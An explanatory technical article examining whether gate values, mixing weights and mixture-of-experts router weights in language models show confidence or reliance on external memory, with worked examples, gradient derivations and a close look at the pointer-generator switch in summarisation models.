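# Whether gate and mixing weights in neural networks show confidence or reliance on external memory

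## What is a gate, and what could its value tell us?

A gate is a number inside a neural network that scales a signal. Most gates lie between 0 and 1, where 0 blocks the signal and 1 lets all of it through. The network learns its gates, or the formulas that produce them, during training. Language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, use gates for many purposes. One is to combine what the main network has computed with something from an external memory. An external memory is any store the main network reads from, such as a source text, a datastore of past examples, a table of word sequences, or a compressed record of earlier text.

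Suppose a model of this sort continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and the gate on its memory has a value of 0.9 at that word. It is natural to conclude that the model trusts its memory here, and perhaps that it is sure of the answer. Similar interpretations appear in published work. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) ran a language model over the Wikipedia article on the company Sakana AI, shaded each token by its gate value, and interpreted values near 1 as "strong reliance" on the memory. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) calls a memory gate "a direct readout" of the relative weight the model puts on its memory. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its gate a "trust gate".

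Such readings may be right, but a gate's value alone does not show that they are. Gates in different places in a network do different arithmetic, and "trusts its memory" can mean several things, one of which can be true without the others.

### Where gates sit

At each step a language model produces an output distribution: a probability for every token it could write next. Some gates act on these distributions directly. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a summariser for news articles that has two of them at every step, one over a fixed vocabulary and one over the words of the article itself. The model mixes them:

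$$P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,C(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\,V(w)$$

Here $V(w)$ is the probability of the word $w$ in the distribution over the vocabulary, and $C(w)$ is its probability in the distribution over the article's words. The number $p_{\text{gen}}$ is a mixing weight, a gate that divides a fixed total between two sources, so that more for one means less for the other. The network computes a new value for every word. A high value favours the vocabulary over the article, which is the external memory here. At 0.9, the article would get only a tenth of the weight. Other models use a constant weight. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong, 2021) describes an earlier system, kNN-LM, that mixes in a distribution built from similar passages in a datastore. Its users tune one weight on held-out text and apply it to every token.

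A memory can also enter further inside the network. Between layers a model carries a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers (a vector) to which each layer adds. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, introduced a memory module called Engram, which looks up the last two or three tokens in a very large table and turns the rows it finds into two vectors, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The key helps to set the gate, and the gate scales the value:

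$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat h_t \cdot \hat k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, the hats mark vectors rescaled to a standard size, $d$ is their number of entries, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The formula leaves out a small smoothing step in the original design. The gate is large when the key and the hidden state point in similar directions, and it changes from token to token, even when the table rows are the same.

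This gate sets how much of $v_t$ is added to the hidden state. It is not a mixing weight, because raising it doesn't reduce the hidden state's own contribution. A gate of 0.9 adds nine-tenths of $v_t$, whatever the length of $v_t$, so it does not mean "90 percent memory". There is also more than one gate to read, since the 27-billion-parameter Engram model computes eight for every token. The design is in current use, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a large model with 196 billion parameters in two Engram modules. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a question about a little-known novel through that model. The largest gates in the question were 0.20–0.26, compared with 0.035 on the word "The", so 0.25 can be a high value.

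Other designs do divide a total at this level. Zhao and Jones multiply the retrieved vector by $g_t$ and a vector computed from the current token by $1 - g_t$. The same $g_t$ also sets how strongly the memory rewrites itself at that token, so it controls storing as well as reading. In the model of Yogatama and colleagues, a high gate value favours local context over memory, and the gate is a vector instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues' system, an agent that operates websites, keeps a block of memory only if its gate score exceeds 0.3, so scores of 0.31 and 0.99 have the same effect.

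Some gates belong to a component and not to a token. An attention head is a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens, and each layer has several working in parallel. Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal (2024), in *Leave No Context Behind*, let every head combine what it finds in nearby text with what it retrieves from a compressed record of everything earlier:

$$A = \sigma(\beta)\,A_{\text{mem}} + (1 - \sigma(\beta))\,A_{\text{local}}$$

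Each head has a single number, $\beta$, which is learned in training and stays fixed afterwards. A head with a gate of 0.9 uses that value for every token, whether it is "Canberra", "the" or a comma. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also learn one gate for each layer that reads from memory, but theirs can rise above 1 and amplify the signal. Constants like these may describe a model, but they can't be used to tell which words the model is sure of.

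Routers are gates over sub-networks. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) lays out the steps for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. The router scores every expert, keeps the four with the highest scores, and turns those four scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer then sums the experts' outputs $E_i(x)$ using the weights $g_i(x)$:

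$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

These weights vary from token to token, and what a given weight means depends on how the model computes it. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists the common options. Scores may come from a softmax function, which makes all the experts share a fixed total, or from a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately. The model may or may not then rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1. In the first few layers of the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed rule picks the experts based on the token's identity, so the choice there doesn't depend on context. A learned router both chooses experts and weights them, and *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that the choice mattered far more than the exact weights in the model it tested.

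### Five claims about one number

Someone who sees the gate of 0.9 at "Canberra" and says that the model trusts its memory might mean any of the following.

1. The answer is likely to be right.
2. The memory is more certain than the main network.
3. The memory contributed much to the computation.
4. The output would change without the memory.
5. The output depends on the specific content of the memory.

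A made-up example with three possible words shows how easily these can differ. The memory and the main network each produce a probability distribution over the words, and the model mixes the two, giving the memory's distribution a weight of 0.9.

| Next word | Memory | Main network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.413 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.361 |
| Melbourne | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.226 |

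The model correctly answers "Canberra" and gives that answer a probability of 0.413, which is its confidence. So the gate is high, but the confidence is middling. If the memory instead held a mistaken entry and gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.99, the same gate would raise the model's probability for "Sydney" to 0.89, and the model would give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Only a large set of answers can show whether a number is associated with correctness. If a model is well calibrated, for example, 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns 80 percent probability are correct. Researchers check this by grouping thousands of answers by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. To support the claim that a high gate value means an answer is probably correct, they would need to do the same with gate values in place of confidence. They should also show that the gate value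 adds information beyond the output probability.

How certain a source is depends on the shape of its distribution, and the usual measure of that is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. Dividing it by $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of options, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, as *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) does for routing weights. On that scale, the memory in the table has an entropy of 0.98, close to the maximum, and the main network 0.10. The memory received nine-tenths of the weight even though it hardly favours any answer. Training discourages a gate from doing this habitually, but nothing in the formula prevents it on a given word. Supporting a claim about relative certainty therefore requires comparing the gate with both entropies over many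 tokens. The claim has no clear meaning for Engram, whose memory supplies a vector rather than a probability distribution. A router's weights do have an entropy, but it measures spread over experts rather than words, so four equally weighted experts may all raise the probability of "Canberra".

Contribution is the claim closest to what a gate does, but the gate is only one factor in it. Of the 0.413 for "Canberra", 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 came through the memory. That share, 76 percent, is the memory's responsibility for the word. If the memory had given "Canberra" only 0.01, its responsibility would have been 8 percent at the same gate. Where a gate scales a vector, the vector's length matters in a similar way. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) points out that an expert's contribution cannot exceed its gate times the length of its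 output, so a large gate on a short output does little. Chen and colleagues estimate the importance of a single lookup (one reading of one entry) as the product of the squared gates at that token, the squared length of the table row, and a constant for how strongly the network amplifies that part of the table. A researcher can measure all of this while the model runs normally.

Testing whether the output would change without the memory requires running the network without it. This is an ablation, which means removing a component or an input and measuring the effect, most often on the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the memory, the loss on "Canberra" is 0.88 (in natural logarithms). Without it, the main network answers alone and the loss falls to 0.02, so the model does better without the memory, even though the memory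 supplied three-quarters of the answer's probability. The chosen word stays the same. Reliance means how much the output would change if someone removed or altered a source. Here it is zero when measured by the chosen word and large when measured by the probabilities, so researchers have to specify which they are measuring. If the two sources had agreed exactly, removing the memory would have changed neither the word nor the probabilities, even with the gate at 0.9.

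Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, apply this kind of test to experts. They set one expert's output to zero at one token and record both the change in loss and how far the layer's output moves, because a change inside the network may not affect the prediction. A network can also rely on a source without being helped by it. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) divides the steps at which a memory changes the model's top token into those where it corrects an error and those where it replaces a correct token. Some of the damage from ablation may also come from putting the network in an unfamiliar state, since it always had its memory in training. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test.

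Evidence from an unaltered model is often a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and near 0 when there is no such tendency. A correlation can show that high gates and uncertain predictions occur on the same tokens, but not why. Chen and colleagues found larger gates on rarer word sequences, and rare words are also hard to predict, so gates and uncertainty could rise together even if neither affects the other. Word frequency would then be a confound, a third property that affects both.

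If removing the memory has a large effect, the model may have depended on that particular entry or just on having any entry there. Suppose another model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 with the right entry in memory, 0.30 with the memory removed, and 0.78 with an entry about an unrelated subject. Removing the memory raises the loss by 0.98, while swapping the entry raises it by 0.03. Nearly all of the benefit comes from having a typical memory vector present. The memory's specificity is the share of the benefit that depends on the right content, about 3 percent here, and only a swap can reveal it. In a model like Engram, the same table rows produce both the key, which helps set the gate, and the value, which carries the content, so swapping whole rows also changes the gate. To test the content alone, an experimenter has to keep the original key and replace only the value.

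## What does training make a gate learn?

Training text gives a language model the correct next token but no correct gate values. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each adjustable number in the network, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that number increased, and moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps determine what a gate learns. The result has a precise probabilistic meaning for a gate that mixes two predictions, but not for a gate that scales a vector inside the network.

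### Gates that mix two predictions

Suppose two components, such as a memory and a main network, gave the token that came next the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The model's own probability for it is

$$p = g\,p_1 + (1-g)\,p_2$$

A sigmoid usually produces the gate from an unbounded number $s$, its logit, so that $g = \sigma(s)$. The slope of the sigmoid is $g(1-g)$, and the loss is $L = -\log p$. The chain rule then gives

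$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -\frac{p_1 - p_2}{p}\,g(1-g) = g - r, \qquad r = \frac{g\,p_1}{p}$$

where $r$ is the responsibility of component 1, its share of the token's probability. A training step moves the logit in proportion to $r - g$. The gate rises when component 1 gave the token a higher probability than component 2 did, and falls when it gave a lower one. In the "Canberra" example the memory had a gate of 0.9 and a responsibility of 0.76, so training on that word would lower the gate.

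The responsibility depends only on the ratio of $p_1$ to $p_2$. Their overall level, which is what confidence concerns, cancels out of the gate's gradient. A token to which the components gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore moves the gate exactly as much as one to which they gave 0.0008 and 0.0004, although the model predicted the first token well and the second very poorly.

Over many tokens in the same kind of context, the upward and downward steps balance when $g$ equals the average responsibility. A gate that can take a different value in each kind of context settles there, or moves toward 0 or 1 if no value in between balances the steps. Its value is then a forecast, made before the next token is known, of which component will give that token the higher probability, not of whether the output will be right. Three examples with only two possible words show how much the gate's value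 can differ from the chance that the output is right.

| Component 1 | Component 2 | True frequency of first word | Best $g$ | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.88 bits |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.97 bits |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | any | 0.47 bits |

Entropy here uses base-2 logarithms, so the maximum for two words is 1 bit. In the top row, the mixture gives the first word a probability of $0.5 + 0.4g$, which matches the true frequency of 0.7 when $g = 0.5$. At that value, component 1 has a responsibility of 0.643 when the first word appears and 0.167 when the second does, so its average responsibility is $0.7 \times 0.643 + 0.3 \times 0.167 = 0.5$, equal to the gate. If the gate had started at 0.9, the average responsibility would have been 0.85, and training would have lowered the gate.

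In the middle row, the mixture gives the first word $0.5 + 0.1g$, which reaches 0.6 only when $g = 1$. The gate is therefore at its maximum even though the output is little better than a coin toss. The gate also does not track the components' relative certainty or how often component 1 does better. In the top row, component 1 is far more certain than the other component (0.47 bits against 1) and does better on 70 percent of tokens, but it gets only half the weight. In the middle row, it is barely more certain and does better on 60 percent of tokens, yet it gets all the weight. Component 1 gets less weight in the top row because its misses add heavily to the loss, since it gives only 0.1 to the word that appears. A component that is better informed and well calibrated will tend both to be more certain and to get more weight, so gate and certainty may well correlate in a real model, but the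 loss does not require it.

When the components are identical, $r = g$ on every token, so the gradient is zero and the gate can have any value. That value depends on where the gate started or what it learned in other contexts. In practice, a memory and a main network often agree on easy tokens. If they give a token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, a gate of 0.5 has a gradient of about 0.0025, so training may affect the gate least on the tokens where the model is surest. The gradient is also small in the middle row of the table. At $g = 0.5$ the average responsibility is 0.505, and raising the gate to 1 would reduce the average loss by only 0.005, so a real gate might stop well short of its best value.

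Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, analysed the best possible gate between a language model and a distribution built from similar stored examples. If the gate must be 0 or 1, the best choice is the source with the lower expected loss, after adding a penalty for using stored examples that lie far from the query. A gate that can take values in between can instead mix the two sources. In the top row of the table, component 1 alone has an expected loss of 0.76 and component 2 alone 0.69, so without a penalty an all-or-nothing gate would discard component 1, but an equal mixture of the two lowers the loss to 0.61. When the components are identical and there is no penalty, as in the bottom row, the intermediate gate has no unique best value, contrary to Biau and Boyer's statement that it has one.

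In one region of their simulation, the language model ranks the right label first but is overconfident, and the best gate switches to the stored examples because their probabilities are closer to the truth. A high memory gate there does not mean the model would have answered wrongly without the memory.

In *Lightweight Adaptive Mixture of Neural and N-gram Language Models*, Bakhtin, Szlam and colleagues (2018) trained a gate under conditions close to those of the derivation. They kept a finished neural language model and a finished table of five-word sequences unchanged, and trained only a small network to set the weight between them at each word. On a benchmark of about a billion words, the neural model had a perplexity of 33.0 and the table 67.0 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). Mixing the two with a fixed weight lowered perplexity to 29.8, which shows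 that giving some weight to a much weaker source can still improve predictions. The trained gate lowered it further, to 28.7.

The gate's inputs included the entropy and the highest probability of the neural model's distribution. A gate given no information from the neural model still reached 28.9, so most of the gate's advantage did not depend on that model's certainty. On a smaller set of newspaper text, the same reduced gate achieved only about half of the improvement, so certainty may matter more there. Bakhtin and colleagues also examined the words to which the table gave a probability more than 0.5 higher than the neural model did. Of these words, 23 percent began with a capital letter, compared with 13 percent of words overall, and many were part of long proper names. If a gate learns to favour the table on names, the type of word is a confound.

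### The original mixture of experts

The responsibility result goes back to the first mixture-of-experts models. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) proposed a system of small expert networks and a gating network that divides a total weight of 1 between them. In a conference paper on the same design, *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan derived the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a gate's logit, which is $r - g$. The sign is opposite because they maximised the likelihood instead of minimising the loss. They described the gate $g$ as the prior probability that a given expert generated the target and the responsibility $r$ as the posterior probability once the target is known, so training moves the prior toward the posterior.

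*Convergence Results for the EM Approach to Mixtures of Experts Architectures* (Jordan and Xu, 1993) gives the same gradient for a whole training set. Few gates are flexible enough to take a separate value in every context. But this gradient implies that, if the logit includes an adjustable constant, the average gate over the training tokens equals the average responsibility once training has fully converged. The same holds within any group of tokens that the logit marks with a yes-or-no input, such as capitalised words. Individual tokens in a group can still have gates far from their responsibilities.

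The summariser of See and colleagues descends directly from the 1991 model. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (Shen, 2022) treats the summariser's choice between writing from the vocabulary and copying from the article as a hidden variable, like the choice of expert in 1991. The gate $p_{\text{gen}}$ affects the loss only through the probability of the target word. If that word does not occur in the article, copying gives it zero probability, so the vocabulary has a responsibility of 1 and the gate rises. If the word occurs in the article but not in the fixed vocabulary, the vocabulary's responsibility is 0 and the gate falls. In both cases, the direction of the gate's change depends on where the word is available, regardless of how confident the model was.

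The components of a summariser or an early mixture of experts learn at the same time as the gate, unlike those in Bakhtin and colleagues' experiment. Jacobs and Jordan showed that each expert's corrections are proportional to its responsibility, so an expert with a small early advantage on some inputs learns more from them and gets even more weight. Jacobs and colleagues observed this when they trained mixtures of four or eight experts on a task with four vowels spoken by 75 people. The experts started with equal weights, and in every run all but two or three ended with almost no weight on any input. These low weights resulted from competition during training and don't measure how uncertain an expert is about a particular vowel.

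### Gates inside the network

The gate between two predictions has a probabilistic meaning because the loss is the negative logarithm of the mixture itself. When a memory adds a vector to the hidden state, further layers usually stand between the gate and the loss. Let the memory add $\alpha v$, with $\alpha = \sigma(a)$, and let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the added vector $\alpha v$. The gradient for the gate's logit is then

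$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\; u \cdot v$$

Training raises the gate when the dot product $u \cdot v$ is negative, meaning that a little more of $v$ would reduce the loss, and lowers it when the dot product is positive. The dot product can be any number, and it contains no responsibility for the gate to match. The gate settles when, on average, a little more of $v$ would neither raise nor lower the loss. A settled gate of 0.3 therefore means that three-tenths of $v$ was about the right amount to add, given everything else in the network, not that the memory has a 30 percent chance of being right.

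Dividing a fixed total between vectors does not restore the probabilistic meaning. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, worked out the case of attention, where softmax weights $\alpha_j$ combine vectors $v_j$ from several positions. With $b_j = u \cdot v_j$ and $\bar b$ for the weighted average of these products, the gradient for the score behind each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(b_j - \bar b)$$

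A weight grows if its vector reduces the loss more than the current average does. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same rule differently and compares it with reinforcement learning, where an action becomes more likely if its reward beats the average. Agarwal and colleagues call the weights responsibilities, but they present the link to mixture models as an analogy, because the vectors respond to error signals from later layers and there is no likelihood over them.

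*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) states that gradients are responsibilities when the normalised mixture is the loss, but that when the softmax sits inside the network, sources compete on how useful they are to later computation. Modern mixture-of-experts layers have the softmax inside the network. Their experts produce vectors, so the proof for the original 1991 system does not establish that a router weight is the probability that an expert is right. Many routers are also trained with load-balancing penalties, which are a further reason not to read their weights as such probabilities.

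### Different gates, same output

Another weakness of a gate on a vector is that only the product $\alpha v$ reaches the rest of the network. A gate of 0.2 on a vector of length 10 adds a vector of length 2, and so does a gate of 0.8 on a vector of length 2.5 that points the same way. Two networks can therefore compute the same thing even if one has gates four times as large. This means the scale of the gate is not identifiable: no amount of data on the network's outputs could determine it. A gate that mixes two probability distributions avoids this problem because probabilities must add up to 1, so the distributions can't be rescaled to offset a change in the gate.

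If a gate has the same value on every token, a network can multiply it by a constant and divide the memory vectors by the same constant without changing their contribution, as long as the new gate stays within its limits. If the gate varies, this exchange is only partly available, because quadrupling 0.2 gives 0.8 but quadrupling 0.5 gives 2, which a sigmoid cannot produce. A sigmoid can come close when the gates are small, since adding a constant to the logit multiplies them all by nearly the same factor. Design choices can also restrict the exchange. If a network rescales every memory vector to one fixed length, only the gate sets the size of the contribution. Without such a constraint, comparing raw gates between two models means little, and comparing tokens within one model is safe only if their memory vectors have similar lengths.

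Other parts of the network can also offset what a gate lets through. Jacobs and colleagues explained that when experts' outputs are blended before the error is measured, each expert learns to cancel the error left by the others. Suppose the target is 10 and two experts with weights of 0.5 produce 14 and 8. Their blend is 11, so training pushes both outputs down, and the second expert moves from 8 toward 6 or 7, further from the target. Hinton uses a picture of this situation in his teaching slides, *Lecture 15*, to argue against simple averaging. The blend may become accurate while neither output is a sensible answer, and an expert's weight is then a poor guide to its quality. The 1991 system avoided this by comparing each expert with the target separately.

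The same algebra allows later layers to offset or amplify what a gated memory adds. If the memory adds 2 units in some direction and the next layer has learned to subtract 1.5 units in response, the net effect is 0.5, even if the gate is near 1. A later layer could also amplify a small contribution that passed through a gate of 0.05. How often trained networks do either must be tested, because the gate's value doesn't show it.

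Parallel gates can also compensate for each other. If two gates scale the same vector and the network adds the results, only the sum of the gates affects the output, so 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.5 and 0.5. If the vectors are merely similar, the outputs are approximately the same. This could happen in Engram, which has eight gates per token. Someone who plots only one of them might find a strong pattern that another gate partly cancels, or miss a role that several gates share.

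Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed two gates to share a role. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. A "forget gate" sets how much of the old state survives each step, and the second gate adjusts that amount. When the forget gate is 0.9, the surviving fraction can be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.99, depending on the second gate. If the fraction is 0.9 at every step, about 0.5 percent of the original state remains after 50 steps, and if it is 0.99, 61 percent remains. Someone who looked only at the forget gate could not tell these cases apart.

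### Gates that stop learning

Gu and colleagues added the second gate because of saturation, the tendency of a sigmoid gate to stop responding to training as it approaches 0 or 1. The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in the gradient is 0.25 when the gate is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9, and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. With the same error signal, the gate's logit therefore moves about 25 times more slowly at 0.99 than at 0.5. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes how this makes values such as 0.99 hard to learn even when the task needs them. Saturation also makes extreme values hard to leave, so a gate near 0 or 1 may reflect its starting value or an early stage of training, when the memory held different content.

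A gate that mixes two predictions is less exposed to saturation. If the gate is 0.99 and the favoured component gave the token a probability of 0.001 while the other gave it 0.9, the favoured component's responsibility is 0.10. The gradient is then 0.89, close to its maximum. The sigmoid is just as flat there, but dividing by the small mixture probability $p$ compensates. A gate on a hidden vector lacks this correction.

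A gate can also fail to learn because too little of the error signal reaches it. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, studied this in recurrent networks, where the signal for a gate at an early step travels back through every later step and can shrink at each one. They trained networks on sequences in which two tokens determined the label and the rest were noise. When those two tokens were always at opposite ends of the sequence, the accuracy of networks with gates fell to about 50 percent on long sequences, which is what a network would score if it recognised which pair of tokens was in use but guessed the label. They then moved both tokens into the last ten positions in 20 percent of the training examples, and average accuracy on the original long sequences rose to roughly 90 percent or more.

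An ungated network with a larger hidden state was also given the easier examples, but it stayed near 50 percent. This suggests that the examples did more than teach the labelling rule, and that the gates played a special role. The gated networks had the same design and test in both conditions, so whether their gates learned to preserve the information depended only on the training examples.

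## Does the copy switch in a summarisation model show uncertainty?

The news summariser that See and colleagues published in 2017 is a good place to look for a gate that shows uncertainty. Its switch, $p_{\text{gen}}$, mixes two word distributions, so it has a probabilistic meaning that gates on hidden vectors lack. Researchers can also record both distributions at every word and compare their entropies with the switch's value.

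### How the switch works

The summariser has two recurrent networks. An encoder reads the article and produces a vector $h_i$ for each word. A decoder writes the summary one word at a time, carrying a state $s_t$ from step to step. At each step the decoder scores every word of the article and turns the scores into attention weights $a_i$, which add up to 1.

These weights have two uses. They combine the article's vectors into a single context vector, $h^*_t = \sum_i a_i h_i$, which the network uses together with $s_t$ to compute a distribution over a vocabulary of 50,000 words. This part is the generator. The same weights also act as the copier, because the probability of copying a word is the total attention on all the places where it occurs in the article. The switch is

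$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_h \cdot h^*_t + w_s \cdot s_t + w_x \cdot x_t + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the previous word of the summary and the other symbols are learned numbers. At 1 the model uses only the generator, and at 0 only the copier. Neither distribution's entropy appears in the formula. But the state and the context vector also produce the generator's distribution, so the switch could follow its entropy indirectly.

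See and colleagues wrote that $p_{\text{gen}}$ is "highest at times of uncertainty". Their examples were the beginnings of sentences, the joins between fragments from different parts of the article, and full stops that cut a copied sentence short. They did not measure uncertainty or say which distribution was uncertain.

### Uncertainty in which distribution?

Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, tested the remark on two sets of news articles. For CNN/DailyMail, where summaries are several sentences long and copying is favoured, they used the model that See and colleagues had released. For XSum, where the task is to write an article's opening sentence from the rest of the article, they trained a model of the same design. As each model summarised the test articles, the researchers recorded $p_{\text{gen}}$ and the entropy of each distribution (scaled from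 0 to 1) at every word.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Average $p_{\text{gen}}$ | 0.204 | 0.828 |
| Correlation with the generator's entropy | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Correlation with the copier's entropy | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Both models tended to favour the generator when its distribution was concentrated on a few words. See and colleagues therefore had the direction wrong if "uncertainty" means the generator's entropy, but right if it means the copier's. For the model they were describing, the correlation with the copier's entropy was only 0.12, which corresponds to 1.4 percent of the variance in $p_{\text{gen}}$, compared with 29 percent for the correlation of 0.54 on XSum.

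The paper's examples better fit uncertainty in the copier. One CNN/DailyMail article begins by reporting that the footballer Raheem Sterling "is not ready to sign a new contract at liverpool", and the model's summary stops after "contract". With invented numbers for illustration, the copier might give "at" a probability of 0.45 here, a full stop 0.30 and "deal" 0.25, while the generator gives the full stop 0.95. If $p_{\text{gen}}$, the generator's weight, is 0.9, the model's probability for the full stop is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. The switch would then be high while the copier was uncertain between the three options, even though the model was quite confident in its output.

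Most people would take a model's uncertainty to mean the entropy of its final mixture, but Wilber and colleagues did not report how $p_{\text{gen}}$ correlates with that entropy. They also did not test whether the switch predicts correct words, which would be hard to do for summaries because many different ones are acceptable. Their results therefore rule out one version of the 2017 remark and give some support to another, but do not directly contradict See and colleagues, who did not define uncertainty and were describing only the highest values of the switch.

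To see which words produced the correlations, Wilber and colleagues calculated a "correlation contribution" for each one. If $x_i$ is the switch at word $i$ and $y_i$ is an entropy, the contribution is

$$CC_i = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sigma_x}\cdot\frac{y_i - \bar y}{\sigma_y}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are averages and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are standard deviations. A word whose switch is 2 standard deviations above average and whose entropy is 1.5 below it contributes −3. The average of all the contributions is the ordinary correlation, so a single contribution can lie far outside the range from −1 to 1.

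In the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Wilber and colleagues plotted, the words linking a high switch to low entropy in the generator were often punctuation marks. Those linking a high switch to high entropy in the copier included "has", "managed" and "sterling", which all occur several times in the article. Wilber and colleagues suggested that the generator may break ties when the article offers several continuations. In an XSum summary, the switch dropped at "smiler", the name of a rollercoaster, where entropy was high in the generator and low in the copier. These are readings of a few randomly chosen summaries, and a word's positive contribution to a link can mean either that the switch and the entropy were both high or that both were low.

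### Full stops and parts of speech

On CNN/DailyMail, the switch's highest values occur mostly at full stops and other sentence-ending punctuation. These marks make up 5 percent of the tokens (words and punctuation) in the summaries but 22 percent of the total $p_{\text{gen}}$. Their average $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.915, compared with about 0.17 for all other tokens. Of the tokens with a value above 0.95, 92 percent are sentence-ending marks.

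Full stops alone can create a correlation. If the generator is nearly certain of them and the switch is high on them, certainty and the switch value will correlate across all tokens even if they are unrelated on every other token. Recalculating the correlation without full stops would show how much of the −0.47 remains, but Wilber and colleagues did not report that figure. Punctuation cannot explain the XSum result this way, because full stops, commas and colons did not significantly predict the switch there.

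The paper uses a linear formula to predict $p_{\text{gen}}$ from properties of a word. The table gives the share of the variance in $p_{\text{gen}}$ that each set of properties explains by itself.

| Properties used | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Entropies of generator and copier | 27.4% | 47.6% |
| Entropies from three separate language models | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| Place in the sentence's grammatical structure | 20.4% | 4.9% |
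| Part of speech | 59.3% | 23.0% |
| All of these | 64.8% | 54.7% |

The shares overlap, so they do not add up to the bottom row. On CNN/DailyMail, adding everything else to part of speech raises the explained share by only 5.5 percentage points. The two entropies explain 27 percent alone, but they can add at most about 5.5 points beyond part of speech. On XSum, adding everything else to part of speech raises the share by 31.7 points, while adding everything else to the entropies raises it by only 7.1. With the same design, the switch mostly follows part of speech on CNN/DailyMail but follows the two entropies much more closely on XSum.

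On CNN/DailyMail, other things being equal, punctuation and words such as "where" and "when" had the highest switch values, while currency symbols and proper names had some of the lowest. The switch was also higher when a larger grammatical boundary separated a word from the previous one, which supports what See and colleagues said about joins. On XSum, proper names and foreign words again had low values, and verbs had high ones.

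Part of speech cannot directly cause the switch's value, because the network computes $p_{\text{gen}}$ before it chooses the word. The decoder's state probably determines both the switch and the word. A state that leads to a full stop gives a high $p_{\text{gen}}$ and low uncertainty in the generator's output, while one that leads to a surname gives a low $p_{\text{gen}}$ and high uncertainty. Word type would then confound the relationship between the switch and uncertainty.

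### A high switch can still produce a copy

A summarisation model can have a high $p_{\text{gen}}$ and still reproduce the article's wording. Wilber and colleagues tested this for full stops by checking whether each one, together with the four tokens before it, also occurs in the article. In the CNN/DailyMail model's summaries, 52 percent of these sequences do, compared with 12 percent in summaries written by people. So although the generator supplied nearly all the full stops, about half of them came exactly where the article had one. They concluded that a high switch lets the model write something new, but that it rarely does.

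Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019), in *Point-less*, saw the same thing in whole sentences. Some matched the article word for word even though the switch, $p_{\text{gen}}$, was high throughout. They attributed this to the sizes of the two distributions. The copier divides its probability among about 400 words and the generator among 50,000, so the copier's top words tend to have higher probabilities. Suppose $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.7, the generator gives its best word a probability of 0.3, and the copier gives a different word 0.9. The generator contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to its word and the copier contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to its own, so the copied word can win even though the copier has a weight of only 0.3.

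The generator can also reproduce text from the article, because it receives the context vector, which the network builds from the article's words. A switch of 1 turns off the copier, but the generator still receives this vector. So $1 - p_{\text{gen}}$ measures only the weight on the copier, not the model's total reliance on the article.

### Raising the switch by hand

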